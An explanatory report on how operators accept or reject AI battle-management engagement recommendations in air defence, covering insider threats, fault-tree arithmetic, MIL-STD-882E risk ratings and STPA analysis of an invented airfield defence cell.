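# Insider threats and operators who reject AI engagement recommendations in military command and control

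## How AI-recommended engagements work and where people intervene

A military command and control (C2) network consists of the people, procedures, sensors, software and links through which commanders direct forces and weapons. Many such networks include a battle management aid, software that fuses sensor data, ranks threats and recommends an engagement to an operator. An engagement recommendation is the aid's advice on whether to fire a given weapon at a given object. A rejection is any case in which the operator does not carry out a recommendation, whether by refusing it, choosing another action or letting time run out.

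Rejecting an AI's engagement recommendation may let a missile through if the recommendation was sound, or save an airliner if it was wrong. A malicious insider can let a missile through by blocking a sound recommendation, or cause an airliner to be shot down by corrupting the software that makes the recommendations. To model these cases, a safety analyst has to know at which points people act, what the system does when they fail to act, and why they might decline to.

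### One engagement in four steps

In an invented example, an air defence cell protects an airfield. One operator approves or rejects engagement recommendations, and one supervisor can stop a launch. A radar picks up a fast, low object heading for the runway. When the aid recommends firing an interceptor at it, a launch can still prevent the impact for about 40 seconds.

*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School study, divides such an engagement into four steps: sense, communicate, engage and assess the kill.

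In the sensing stage, radars and other sensors detect the object, follow it and gather data on what it is. The aid merges their reports into a track, the system's continuously updated record of one detected object, and gives the track an identity such as friend, unknown or hostile. It bases this label on the object's position, speed and electronic emissions, and on its reply to an "identification friend or foe" query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. In the example, the operator supervises by checking that the aid has not split one aircraft into two tracks, and by comparing the label with information the software may lack, such as a late change to the flight schedule. Mistakes at this stage carry into later ones, because a recommendation to shoot down a returning friendly jet follows logically once the jet is labelled "hostile".

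The next step is called "communicate", although most of the deciding happens in it. The aid shares the track over the network, estimates where the object will strike, ranks it against other threats and proposes a course of action. The operator compares the proposal with standing procedures and with the rules of engagement, the orders that state when forces may fire, and then approves it, rejects it or chooses another option. Cruz and colleagues note that a person in this position slows the engagement down. In the example, the 40 seconds start here, and the operator spends part of them reading the screen.

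If the operator approves, an engagement command goes out and the third step starts. The system selects a launcher, sends it the launch command and fires. Software can do all of this, or people can do parts of it. In the example, the operator has little left to do, while the supervisor watches and can still stop the launch. A failure at this step is immediately dangerous because it involves a live interceptor, and Cruz and colleagues see that as a reason to provide a manual override.

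For the kill assessment, sensors track the interceptor and its target, and the aid uses their data to determine whether the interceptor hit. The engagement ends if the aid reports a kill. After a reported miss, the cell returns to the first step for another shot if there is time, which there probably isn't in the example. The operator has to understand the message and know the procedure for firing again. A miss reported as a kill is especially dangerous because the threat is still flying and nobody is trying to stop it any more.

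### Who has to act before a weapon fires

Battle management aids can perform the same calculations and still leave very different tasks to people.

| Arrangement | What the software does | What the person does | Result if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Identifies and ranks threats, recommends an engagement | Sets up and orders the engagement | No shot |
| Action after approval | Prepares the engagement and waits | Approves or rejects it | No shot |
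| Action unless a person objects | Starts the engagement when a track meets preset conditions | Halts it in time, if necessary | Shot |

The last column matters for safety analysis because the same human failure can lead to opposite accidents depending on the mode. If an operator freezes, the shot doesn't happen under the first two arrangements but goes ahead under the third. Both outcomes are possible in the invented cell. The operator must approve a launch, so it can't happen if the operator stays silent. After approval, the supervisor can only object, which means the launch goes ahead if the supervisor says nothing.

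*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two American systems, the Navy's ship-based Aegis and the Army's ground-based Patriot air defence system. Crews of both can identify tracks by hand or let the software do it. In Patriot's semiautomatic mode, the software identifies and prioritises threats, and a user engages them manually. Aegis has a similar setting. How far the crew is taking advice or giving approval depends on how much of the engagement it still has to set up. Both systems also have a mode in which they fire at any threat that meets set parameters without human action, although a user can halt the engagement.

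Policy documents use different terms for the same distinctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* equates "human in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. With a "human on the loop", the operator can monitor and halt the weapon. A weapon with the "human out of the loop" selects and engages targets without further intervention. These categories go back to Pentagon Directive 3000.09, whose current definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The definitions may change soon, since a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate the existing terms.

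The confusion also appears in official statements. In the NOTUS article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The 2023 text is looser, requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts supervised weapons that protect an installation against time-critical or saturation attacks and fire only at equipment. An airfield's defences could well fall under that exemption.

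Even a real approval step may give less control than it appears to. During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot twice misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died in the resulting friendly fire. Kahn and colleagues report cases in which the system was in semiautomatic mode and a user confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. Annett and Giordano (2026) offer one explanation in *Losing the Loop*. At the second of their five proposed levels of autonomy, software ranks the options, and they expect the ranking to shape what a person perceives before any deliberation starts. The scale is conceptual and they present no measurements for it. It does suggest that an analyst should ask what information the operator had besides the recommendation, since an approval based on nothing else adds no independent check.

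### Systems in use in 2026

Automated air defence is decades old. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx (a gun system that defends ships at close range) among the fielded systems with autonomous functions. Yet in 2021 Cruz and colleagues wrote that air and missile defence took place without AI or machine learning, by which they meant software that learns from data instead of following preset rules.

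The United States used AI-enabled decision aids for offensive targeting in its 2026 war against Iran, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The best known is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which American forces used to attack about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command maintains that humans made the final targeting decisions.

Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon was still seeking missile defence software to fuse sensor data on space and missile threats fast enough for operational decisions, because existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart. The command and control system for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, is also taking form, and senior military leaders see a key role for AI in it, according to Aviation Week's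 *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

These purchases have raised concerns that people will use the software too little and that they will have no time to check it. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before leaders and operators are comfortable with AI agents. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing that same month feared AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets.

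### Two opposite losses

Both worries are about an accident in which either a threat gets through and destroys what the cell was protecting, or the cell hits a wrong target, such as a friendly jet or a civil airliner. The Department of Defense calls the use of force against something that commanders or operators did not mean to attack an "unintended engagement". Never firing would prevent such engagements but leave the airfield undefended. The department's directive requires designers to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and states that this does not mean "never engaging targets".

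The relative size of the two dangers depends heavily on what is in the sky. In the first 30 days of combat in Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks amid 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to a Defense Science Board task force cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. That is more than 4,000 sorties for each attack. With that much air traffic, even a low rate of misidentification puts many friendly crews at risk.

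Analysts work backwards from these losses. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. In the invented cell, one hazard is a hostile track with no interceptor assigned and little time left. Another is a friendly aircraft labelled "hostile" while a launcher is ready. Neither is an accident yet, because the missile may miss the runway and the supervisor may stop the launch. A failure mode is a specific way a person, component or link fails and contributes to a hazard. For example, a radar may drop a track, or an operator may misread a display.

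Two human failure modes are disuse and automation bias. Disuse is the neglect of a sound automated aid, usually from distrust. Kahn and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison of the United States Military Academy with the general public, use the related term "algorithm aversion" for premature distrust of automated outputs. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. It can lead an operator to fire wrongly because the aid recommended it, or to overlook a threat because the aid raised no alert.

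Disuse and automation bias can each let a threat through or lead to an attack on the wrong target. Automation bias can let a threat through, as with the missed alert. Disuse can cause a wrong-target loss if the aid correctly recommends holding fire on an airliner and the operator shoots anyway. An analyst therefore has to record what the aid recommended, and whether that was right, before deciding what effect a rejection had.

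### Five reasons behind one log entry

Suppose the operator in the hypothetical cell presses "reject" with 12 seconds left and no interceptor launches. The log shows the track number, the recommendation to fire, the time and the button press, which are consistent with at least five explanations for the rejection.

The operator may have disagreed for a good reason, knowing that a friendly jet with a broken transponder was due back on that heading. Or the operator may have made an honest error, reading the altitude of a neighbouring track and concluding that the object was climbing away. The operator may also have distrusted the aid after two false alarms that morning and stopped looking at its evidence. Delay would produce the same entry if the operator spent half a minute trying to reach someone who could confirm the identity, got no answer and pressed the button because no time was left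 to check. Finally, the operator may have acted maliciously, knowing that the track was hostile and wanting it to get through.

In the last case the operator is an insider, a person with authorised access who harms the system on purpose, under coercion or through negligence. A technician who carelessly leaves a console unlocked counts as an insider even without meaning any harm. A coerced operator who knowingly blocks a sound engagement is harder to classify, but among types of rejection the case fits best with malice, because the operator understands that the recommendation is right and blocks it anyway.

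More detailed logging helps only a little. It can distinguish a pressed button from an expired timer, but a saboteur and a hesitant operator can both let the timer expire. Reasons can also overlap, since an operator who distrusts the aid will check more and so run late. The outcome doesn't reveal the operator's reason either, because a distrustful operator sometimes saves a friendly aircraft by luck, and a careful one can reject a recommendation on good evidence and still be wrong.

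Cruz and colleagues list mistrust of a recommendation as a safety concern under the communicate step, where they class it as a problem of programming and human-machine interaction. They list failure to follow a recommendation under the engage step as an adversarial attack, and note that it may be an insider threat. A single missed launch could go under either heading. If analysts treat every rejection as possible sabotage, honest operators will learn to approve bad advice. Analysts who attribute every rejection to distrust will respond with more training, even when the operator is a saboteur.

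To determine why an operator rejected a recommendation, investigators need evidence from outside the log: what the screen showed at that moment, what the operator had heard over the radio, and how other trained operators respond to a replay of the same picture. An insider who waits for an ambiguous track could pass all of these checks, because a loyal operator might well have made the same choice.

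## Building a fault tree and rating the risks

An analyst can estimate how much rejected recommendations add to the danger even when nobody can tell why an operator rejected them. The usual tool is a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

### From the accident back to its causes

The analyst writes the accident at the top of the page and asks what could directly cause it. Each answer becomes a box underneath. The analyst then asks the same question about each box, and stops at failures that need no further explanation, such as a broken launcher. Gates connect the boxes. An OR gate means that any one of the failures below it is enough to cause the event above, while an AND gate means that all of them have to happen.

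In the invented air defence cell, a missile gets through if the aid's recommendation comes too late, if the operator rejects or delays a sound recommendation, or if the launcher fails. (The tree ignores interceptors that launch and miss.) Any of these is enough, so they sit under an OR gate. Suppose the aid is late 2% of the time, the operator rejects or delays 10% of the time and the launcher fails 3% of the time. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so that one makes the others neither more nor less likely. Adding the chances gives 15%, which is slightly too high because it counts twice any engagement in which two things go wrong. The correct method is to multiply the chances that each part works and subtract the result from 1:

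1 − (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.97) = 1 − 0.85554 ≈ 0.144

The missile gets through 14.4% of the time, mostly because of the operator. A perfect launcher would lower the figure only to 11.8%, while an operator who never rejected or delayed sound advice would lower it to 4.9%.

The result therefore depends heavily on the 10%, which is an invented number. Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), a set of safety rules for an Air Force test centre, puts the probability of human error in safety-critical applications at 0.001 to 0.1. The missile gets through 5.0% of the time at the low end of that range and 14.4% at the high end. The range covers only errors, so operators who deliberately reject sound advice, from distrust or malice, would add to the risk.

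The opposite accident, shooting down a friendly jet, needs its own tree. It happens only if the aid recommends firing at the jet, the operator approves, and the supervisor lets the launch go ahead. An operator who rejects the recommendation therefore prevents this accident, although rejection is a failure in the first tree. The three events sit under an AND gate, so the analyst multiplies their chances. If the aid wrongly recommends firing at 2% of friendly jets, the operator approves 30% of those recommendations, and the supervisor lets 30% of those launches proceed, the cell shoots down 0.18% of the friendly jets it tracks.

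Independence matters much more under an AND gate. In the first tree, the probability stays between 10% and 15% however the failures overlap. In the second, if the supervisor looks at the same display as the operator and always makes the same mistake, the supervisor's check catches nothing and the probability more than triples, to 0.6%. A malicious insider can create that kind of overlap deliberately.

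### The Naval Postgraduate School study

The 2021 study by Cruz and colleagues applied fault trees to AI-enabled aids for air and missile defence. Five systems engineering students wrote it. Two worked for the Missile Defense Agency, two worked for the Army, and one was a Marine Corps major. They modelled a generic engagement, looked for ways each step could go wrong, and built fault trees for three scenarios.

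Their work was part of a larger project led by Bonnie Johnson, the systems engineer who also advised them. Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) describe the project's five strands in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*. Johnson drew up a taxonomy of safety risks, root causes and remedies. Students took on the other four strands: decision risk, trust between people and machines, the air defence study, and the data that AI systems need. The project concluded that AI in weapons decisions introduces dangerous failures whose root causes may be hard to detect, predict or prevent. It gave three reasons: the systems adapt and can behave unexpectedly, they depend on large amounts of sound data, and operators have to trust them to the right degree. On trust, Johnson and colleagues accept that engagement decisions may have to be more automated when time is very short.

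Cruz and colleagues sort failures into four types, and a single problem can belong to several of them:

- An operational failure is a breakdown within a system or between systems, such as a launcher malfunction.
- A programming failure is an error in the AI, for example one that makes it label a hostile object as harmless.
- An adversarial attack can be hacking, an insider threat or an enemy trick that teaches the software to recognise things wrongly.
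- A human-machine interaction failure can come from a confusing interface, a misread message or a lack of trust.

They then list 30 numbered safety concerns across the four steps of an engagement, and ten hazards common to computer systems. The two concerns that could cover an operator rejecting a recommendation are C-7, mistrust of the AI's recommendation, and E-7, "Not following command recommendation (possible insider threat)". They trace C-7 to both the aid and the crew, but E-7 only to the warfighter and an adversary.

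Hazard H-8 covers insider threats in general. The paper gives it a medium likelihood and a critical impact, and rates the risk as high because an insider already has access to the system. Of the other nine common hazards, only corrupt or incorrect data gets a high rating. To counter insiders, the paper proposes vetting, signed acceptable-use policies, limited account privileges, regular audits and whitelisting, which blocks unapproved programs and changes. Most of these measures target a technician who tampers with the software, whereas an operator who presses "reject" in bad faith is using a valid account to do something the account allows.

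### Three scenarios and one tree in full

In the first scenario, an intercontinental ballistic missile, probably with a nuclear warhead, is heading for the United States. The crew works out a response from its concept of operations, the written plan for how it fights. The aid works out its own response, which may differ from the crew's.

The second scenario puts a destroyer in contested waters. Its aid has observed many drone swarms, all apparently harmless, and its model of a swarm is based on them. A smaller swarm then approaches, the aid doesn't recognise it as a threat, and the drones attack the ship. An enemy could arrange this by sending harmless swarms first. Cruz and colleagues also built a tree for the reverse mistake, in which the ship fires at harmless drones. They write that this "may not pose an inherent safety concern", although it could provoke an enemy attack. That may be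 fair when the targets are unmanned, but an analyst who used the same reasoning in a tree for crowded airspace would leave out the risk to people on board aircraft.

In the third scenario, two aids give conflicting outputs on how to defend an airfield. The strategic-level aid recommends dealing with hostile bombers, while the tactical-level aid selects cruise missiles instead. The crew's mistrust of the strategic aid is one of seven failure modes here, with a medium-low likelihood, a critical impact and a moderate rating. The proposed remedy is better programming, so that each aid can take account of the others' recommendations.

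The missile defence tree has the most to do with rejection. Its accident is the loss of life and assets, from the incoming warhead or from the interceptors sent to stop it. Four hazards can lead there: a slow response, an ineffective countermeasure, the selection of the wrong object to hit, and an intercept at the wrong place or time. Under each hazard the authors separate the crew's failures from the AI's, which produces these 15 boxes:

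| Hazard | Filed under | Failure mode | Likelihood | Impact | Risk in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow response | Crew | No decision in time | High | Critical | High |
| Slow response | Crew | Procedures with the aid not completed in time | Medium low | Moderate | Low |
| Slow response | AI | Recommendation comes late | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Slow response | AI | Recommendation not updated in time | Low | Serious | Low |
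| Ineffective countermeasure | Crew | Conflicting recommendations | Medium high | Critical | High |
| Ineffective countermeasure | AI | Countermeasure miscalculated | Medium low | Serious | Moderate |
| Ineffective countermeasure | AI | Misfire protocol or calculation fails | Medium high | Critical | High |
| Wrong object selected | Crew | Outdated concept of operations | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Wrong object selected | Crew | Limited training | Medium high | Moderate | Moderate |
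| Wrong object selected | AI | Impact miscalculated | Medium low | Critical | Moderate |
| Wrong object selected | AI | Subsystem error missed | Medium | Serious | Moderate |
| Wrong place or time | Crew | Decision delayed by conflicting recommendations | Medium high | Serious | High |
| Wrong place or time | Crew | Incorrect concept of operations or training | Medium high | Moderate | Moderate |
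| Wrong place or time | AI | Impact miscalculated | Medium | Critical | High |
| Wrong place or time | AI | Recommendation not updated in time | Medium | Critical | High |

Two failure modes appear twice, so there are 13 different ones. The crew's failure to decide in time is the only box with a high likelihood. The authors reason that leaders who have come up with a different solution from the AI's will probably not settle the matter quickly. They propose training, an up-to-date concept of operations and a required reaction time. For most of the AI's failures, they want the AI to follow the same concept of operations as the crew and take the crew's input into account.

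### Problems with the classifications

Cruz and colleagues give adversarial attack as the only failure type for E-7. This is too narrow because operators also reject recommendations for honest reasons. The classification allows more than one type per concern, and the neighbouring concern about an incorrect interceptor launch has three: operational, adversarial and interaction.

The missile defence tree has the opposite gap, because it is about a crew that may not follow the aid, but none of its 13 failure modes is adversarial. Insiders get a high rating among the common hazards but have no box in this tree, where they could do the most obvious harm.

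The fault tree places "conflicting recommendations" on the crew's side, which assumes that the aid was right. If the aid has miscalculated and the crew has the better plan, the failure is the aid's. The paper's own summary of the tree supports this reading, because it classes this failure mode as operational and programming and doesn't mention human-machine interaction. The proposed remedy, to have the aid and the crew work from the same concept of operations, would reduce disagreements, but it would also make the crew less likely to catch any mistake in that document.

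No box in the fault tree covers a crew that accepts a wrong recommendation, though Cruz and colleagues discuss over-reliance in their conclusion. A poster by Johnson and colleagues lists operators who trust the system too much alongside those who distrust or ignore it. In a tree used for calculation, an AND gate would join an AI miscalculation that the crew could catch with the crew's failure to catch it.

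### Problems with the scores

Some of the ratings contradict each other. Failure of the misfire protocol is a high risk in the text but a moderate one in the summary table. A late recommendation from the AI is a low risk in the text but appears in the lists of both low and high risks. Conflicting recommendations have a medium-high likelihood and a critical impact in the risk chapter, but a medium likelihood and a minor impact in the conclusion. The impact of the general hazard of user error is rated minor because the AI will be making the recommendations, but in the missile defence tree a crew that doesn't act on them is a threat to life.

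One repeated box also has inconsistent ratings. The AI's failure to update its recommendation has a low likelihood under one hazard and a medium likelihood under another. Its impact may well differ between the two, but the same basic failure should have the same probability wherever it appears in a fault tree.

The authors averaged each scenario's individual ratings to get its overall rating. Low, moderate and high are ordinal grades, which rank risks without measuring the distance between them, so their average has no fixed meaning. If low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, the missile defence scenario averages 2.13 and the destroyer scenario 2.22. Both averages are closest to moderate, but the authors rate the missile defence scenario moderate and the destroyer scenario high, without stating where the boundary lies.

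If the grades are scored 1, 10 and 100, so that each is ten times as bad as the one below, missile defence becomes the riskier scenario, averaging 43.6 against the destroyer's 39.0. If the misfire protocol is then rated moderate, as in the summary table, missile defence drops to 37.6 and the destroyer is again the riskier scenario. The ranking therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scores and on which rating of the misfire protocol the reader accepts.

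Averaging can also make the risk look lower when an analyst adds a failure to the list. Suppose an analyst finds a fourth way for the missile to get through in the invented cell, with a 1% chance. The chance that the missile gets through rises from 14.4% to 15.3%, but the average of the separate chances falls from 5% to 4%.

Cruz and colleagues write that because their study is hypothetical, "failure mode risks are unquantifiable". They based their ratings on their tactical knowledge and their experience with the Risk Management Framework, a government process for protecting information systems. They recommend quantified analyses once somebody develops the aids. Their lists of possible failures are a useful starting point, but the ratings don't provide the percentages that a fault tree needs.

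### How MIL-STD-882 rates a risk

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, is a standard for this kind of rating in American weapons programmes. Cruz and colleagues cite it for tracing failure paths but rate risks with the information security framework.

GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists a revision of the 2012 text, Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as the active edition. Department of Defense slides show that the revised foreword mentions the risk of civilian harm. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend a larger revision, which would become 882F, or replacing the standard with one from outside government. The Arnold rules of 1 May 2026 still cite 882E with Change 1, so that is probably the edition in force.

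Under the standard, an analyst identifies the mishap each hazard could lead to and rates its severity and probability. Severity has four categories, and the worst consequence decides which one applies. In the 2012 text, a mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could make someone miss at least a day's work or do at least $100,000 of damage, and anything smaller is negligible. (Environmental damage has its own thresholds.) "Critical" is the second-highest of four grades in the standard but the highest of five in the study by Cruz and colleagues, so an analyst who copied H-8's "critical" rating into a military safety file would accidentally downgrade it.

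Probability runs from frequent, which means likely to occur often in the life of an item, to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A sixth level, eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist, and no amount of training or warning can get a hazard there. A matrix combines the two scales:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
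| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The rating determines who may accept the risk. At Arnold, a high risk needs the approval of the commander of the whole complex and a review every year, while a squadron commander can accept a low risk for three years.

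A hazard probability also needs a period of exposure, and the Arnold Engineering Development Complex rules describe it as meaningless without one. In the invented cell, each missile has a 14.4% chance of getting through. If the system faces ten missiles during its life and the engagements are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 79%.

The standard's definition of a mishap covers only unintentional harm. Shooting down a misidentified airliner clearly qualifies. Read literally, though, the definition excludes a missile that hits the runway because an insider blocked the shot against it, since both the insider and the enemy intended that harm. An analyst therefore has to decide explicitly to include sabotage.

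### What the matrix hides

The top severity category, "catastrophic", has no upper limit. It covers both one death and the destruction of a city, so a missile that kills a single technician gets the same severity rating as the nuclear strike in the first scenario. The matrix can also fail to show improvements. A marginal mishap is rated "medium" whether it is occasional, remote or improbable, so a safeguard could make it far rarer without changing its rating.

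The Arnold rules point out that one step down in severity isn't equivalent to one step down in probability, because the matrix does not use a logarithmic scale for both. Under those rules, analysts should not normally claim a reduction in both at once. The labels also differ between documents. Arnold treats the standard's "serious" as medium when rating a system and as high when rating software.

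For judging rejections, the matrix's main flaw is that it gives two opposite accidents the same rating. Suppose that during its life the invented cell faces ten missiles and tracks 1,000 friendly jets. With the percentages above, it would let through about 1.4 missiles and shoot down about 1.8 jets. Both accidents are likely to happen at least once and to kill people, so both count as high risks. The ratings therefore don't help a commander decide whether operators should approve recommendations more or less readily.

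The standard gives clearer guidance on ranking safeguards. The best option is a design that removes the hazard, followed by design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally procedures, training, signs and protective equipment. Programmes should avoid relying on the last group alone for catastrophic or critical mishaps. Most of the measures Cruz and colleagues propose for the crew's failure to decide in time fall into that group, even though they rate that failure as highly as any in the tree.

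### Rating software by how much it controls

LDRA, which sells software testing tools, quotes the standard's explanation that analysts cannot estimate software reliability in the same way as hardware reliability, because software is generally specific to one application. They instead assess how much control the software has and how severe a mishap it could contribute to. The five control categories run from autonomous software to software with no safety impact. Combined with the four severity categories, they produce a criticality index, which determines the minimum analysis and testing the software must undergo.

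The rating of a battle management aid therefore depends partly on the operator's role. An aid that fires unless somebody objects has more control than one that only gives advice. But giving an advisory aid a low control category assumes that the person who approves its recommendations actually checks them.

The index indicates how thoroughly to examine the software. It doesn't give a probability of failure, so it can't supply the 2% for a late recommendation in the fault tree. Testing could provide that number. It is much harder to estimate how often an aid that works as its programmers intended will still give bad advice because a sensor report arrived late or the crew had changed a setting. Such an accident may involve no broken part. The Arnold rules recommend fault trees in general, but for software and control systems they also recommend considering STPA, a method for finding unsafe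 commands and missing feedback.

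## Analysing the network as a control structure

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents that can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. The STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) gives an example from naval aviation. In a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. Nothing on the aircraft had broken, but an antenna stood between the dummy missile and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

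STPA treats safety as a problem of control. People and software give commands based on feedback about what they control. An analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the unsafe control actions and works out how each could happen.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The invented air defence cell has two:

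- L-1: An incoming weapon kills people or destroys equipment at the airfield.
- L-2: The cell kills people in a friendly or civil aircraft.

This definition does not depend on intent, so a missile that an insider let through counts as a loss, although a literal reading of MIL-STD-882E would exclude it.

For the hazards, Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten and leaving out causes and individual components. The cell needs only three:

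- H-1: A hostile object is approaching, and no engagement is under way that can stop it in time.
- H-2: A friendly or civil aircraft is the target of an engagement or in the interceptor's path.
- H-3: The cell has too few interceptors left for the threats it faces.

H-1 and H-3 can lead to L-1, and H-2 can lead to L-2. Under these rules, a "hostile" label on a friendly jet is a cause of H-2, not a hazard in itself. The analyst then inverts each hazard into a constraint, such as "the cell must never engage a friendly aircraft."

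### Drawing the control structure

A control structure is a diagram with the highest authority at the top. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. For the invented cell, it contains these controllers:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Rules of engagement, flight schedule | Radio reports from the cell |
| Supervisor | Instructions to the operator, "stop launch" | The aid's display, the operator's spoken reports |
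| Operator | "Approve engagement", "reject", corrections to a track's identity | The aid's display, radio messages |
| Battle management aid | Radar tasking, launch command | Radar data, replies to identification queries, launcher status |

The engagement recommendation counts as feedback because it goes up from the aid to an operator who has the authority to decide. Leveson and Thomas write that analysts who confuse feedback with commands usually get much the same results, because they catch the problem in the next step.

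In STPA, a control structure "does not assume obedience". People may not follow a command, and designers may not want them to follow every command, since disregarding one can prevent a loss. STPA therefore suits the study of rejected recommendations, because it doesn't assume that an operator who departs from the advice has made a mistake.

Drawing the control structure can expose a flaw before anyone has estimated a probability. In this cell, the operator and the supervisor both rely on the aid's display, so a wrong label misleads them both. In the fault tree, this kind of overlap more than tripled the chance of shooting down a friendly jet.

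People who share control can also misunderstand each other. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) applied a version of STPA for coordination problems to a Norwegian certification course. The trainees managed up to three drones and switched between two roles. Around these switches, they occasionally mistook orders for a colleague's suggestions, or the reverse, which delayed tasks. Alerts also sometimes overwhelmed them. The analysis draws on two sessions from a single day, one of them interrupted by wind, so it can't show how common these problems are. But a similar misunderstanding could easily happen in the invented cell if the operator took the supervisor's "looks hostile to me" as an order to fire.

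### Unsafe ways to approve an engagement

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because a controller gives it, fails to give it, mistimes it or applies it for the wrong duration. Leveson and Thomas write that these four types are provably complete. For each unsafe control action, the analyst records the controller, type, command, context and resulting hazard. The context has to be the real situation, not the controller's belief about it, because the next step covers mistaken beliefs.

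The table below covers the operator's command "approve engagement", on the assumption that an approval stays in force until the interceptor launches or the operator withdraws it.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not approve a sound recommendation to fire at a hostile object that nothing else can stop | H-1 |
| Given wrongly | The operator approves fire at a friendly or civil aircraft | H-2 |
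| Given wrongly | The operator approves fire at debris or at a duplicate track | H-3 |
| Given wrongly | The operator approves an interceptor that cannot reach the hostile object | H-1, H-3 |
| Too early | The operator approves while a friendly jet is still crossing the interceptor's path | H-2 |
| Too late | The operator approves after the 40 seconds have run out | H-1, H-3 |
| Out of order | The operator approves a second shot before learning that the first one hit | H-3 |
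| Stopped too soon | The operator withdraws approval for a shot at a hostile object before launch | H-1 |
| Applied too long | The operator leaves an approval in force after the track has jumped to a friendly jet | H-2 |

If approval were a single button press with no duration, the last two rows would not apply, and "withdraw approval" would get its own table. The supervisor's "stop launch" command also needs its own table. That table would be almost the reverse of this one, because failing to issue the command is dangerous when the target is friendly.

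Refusing to fire at an airliner doesn't appear in the table because it leads to none of the three hazards. The second row covers both an operator who fires at an airliner despite the aid's correct recommendation to hold fire and one who follows a wrong recommendation to fire. In STPA, the analyst separates these two cases only when looking for causes.

Under the constraints from the first two rows, the operator must approve fire at hostile objects and must not approve fire at friendly ones. Pressing operators to approve more readily helps meet the first constraint but makes the second harder to meet. Information that distinguishes hostile from friendly objects within 40 seconds helps with both.

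The analyst can't delete a row just because the supervisor would probably catch the mistake. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method, so the analysis has to include the case where the supervisor doesn't catch it.

### When the operator or the aid has the wrong picture

In the last step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. A controller may break down, follow a poor decision rule, receive an unsafe instruction or have a wrong process model (its internal picture of what it controls). The analyst also looks at safe commands that have no effect, such as an approval that the network fails to deliver.

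Suppose the operator's picture is wrong. The flight schedule shows a friendly jet with a broken transponder returning on the same heading as the incoming object. The jet has landed at another base, which told headquarters, but no procedure requires headquarters to tell the cell. The aid correctly labels the object, a missile, "hostile" and recommends firing. The operator sees that the object hasn't answered the identification query, as would happen with a broken transponder, so he rejects the recommendation and the missile hits the runway.

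Everyone in this scenario followed procedure and every device worked. An operator who trusted the aid more would have stopped this missile, but might also fire at the jet on a day when it does come back. Sending landing reports to the cell would avoid both accidents.

Now suppose a hostile drone and a friendly jet cross, and for a few seconds the radar can't distinguish them. When they separate, the aid has swapped their labels. It recommends firing at the jet, and the operator, whose screen doesn't show that the tracks have just crossed, approves. The supervisor sees the same label and lets the launch go ahead. The aid doesn't recommend firing at the drone, which is now labelled "friend", and the drone reaches the airfield.

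One swapped pair of labels caused both losses. Rejecting the recommendation would have saved the jet but wouldn't have stopped the drone. To prevent both losses, the aid has to flag tracks that have crossed and query them again before it recommends anything.

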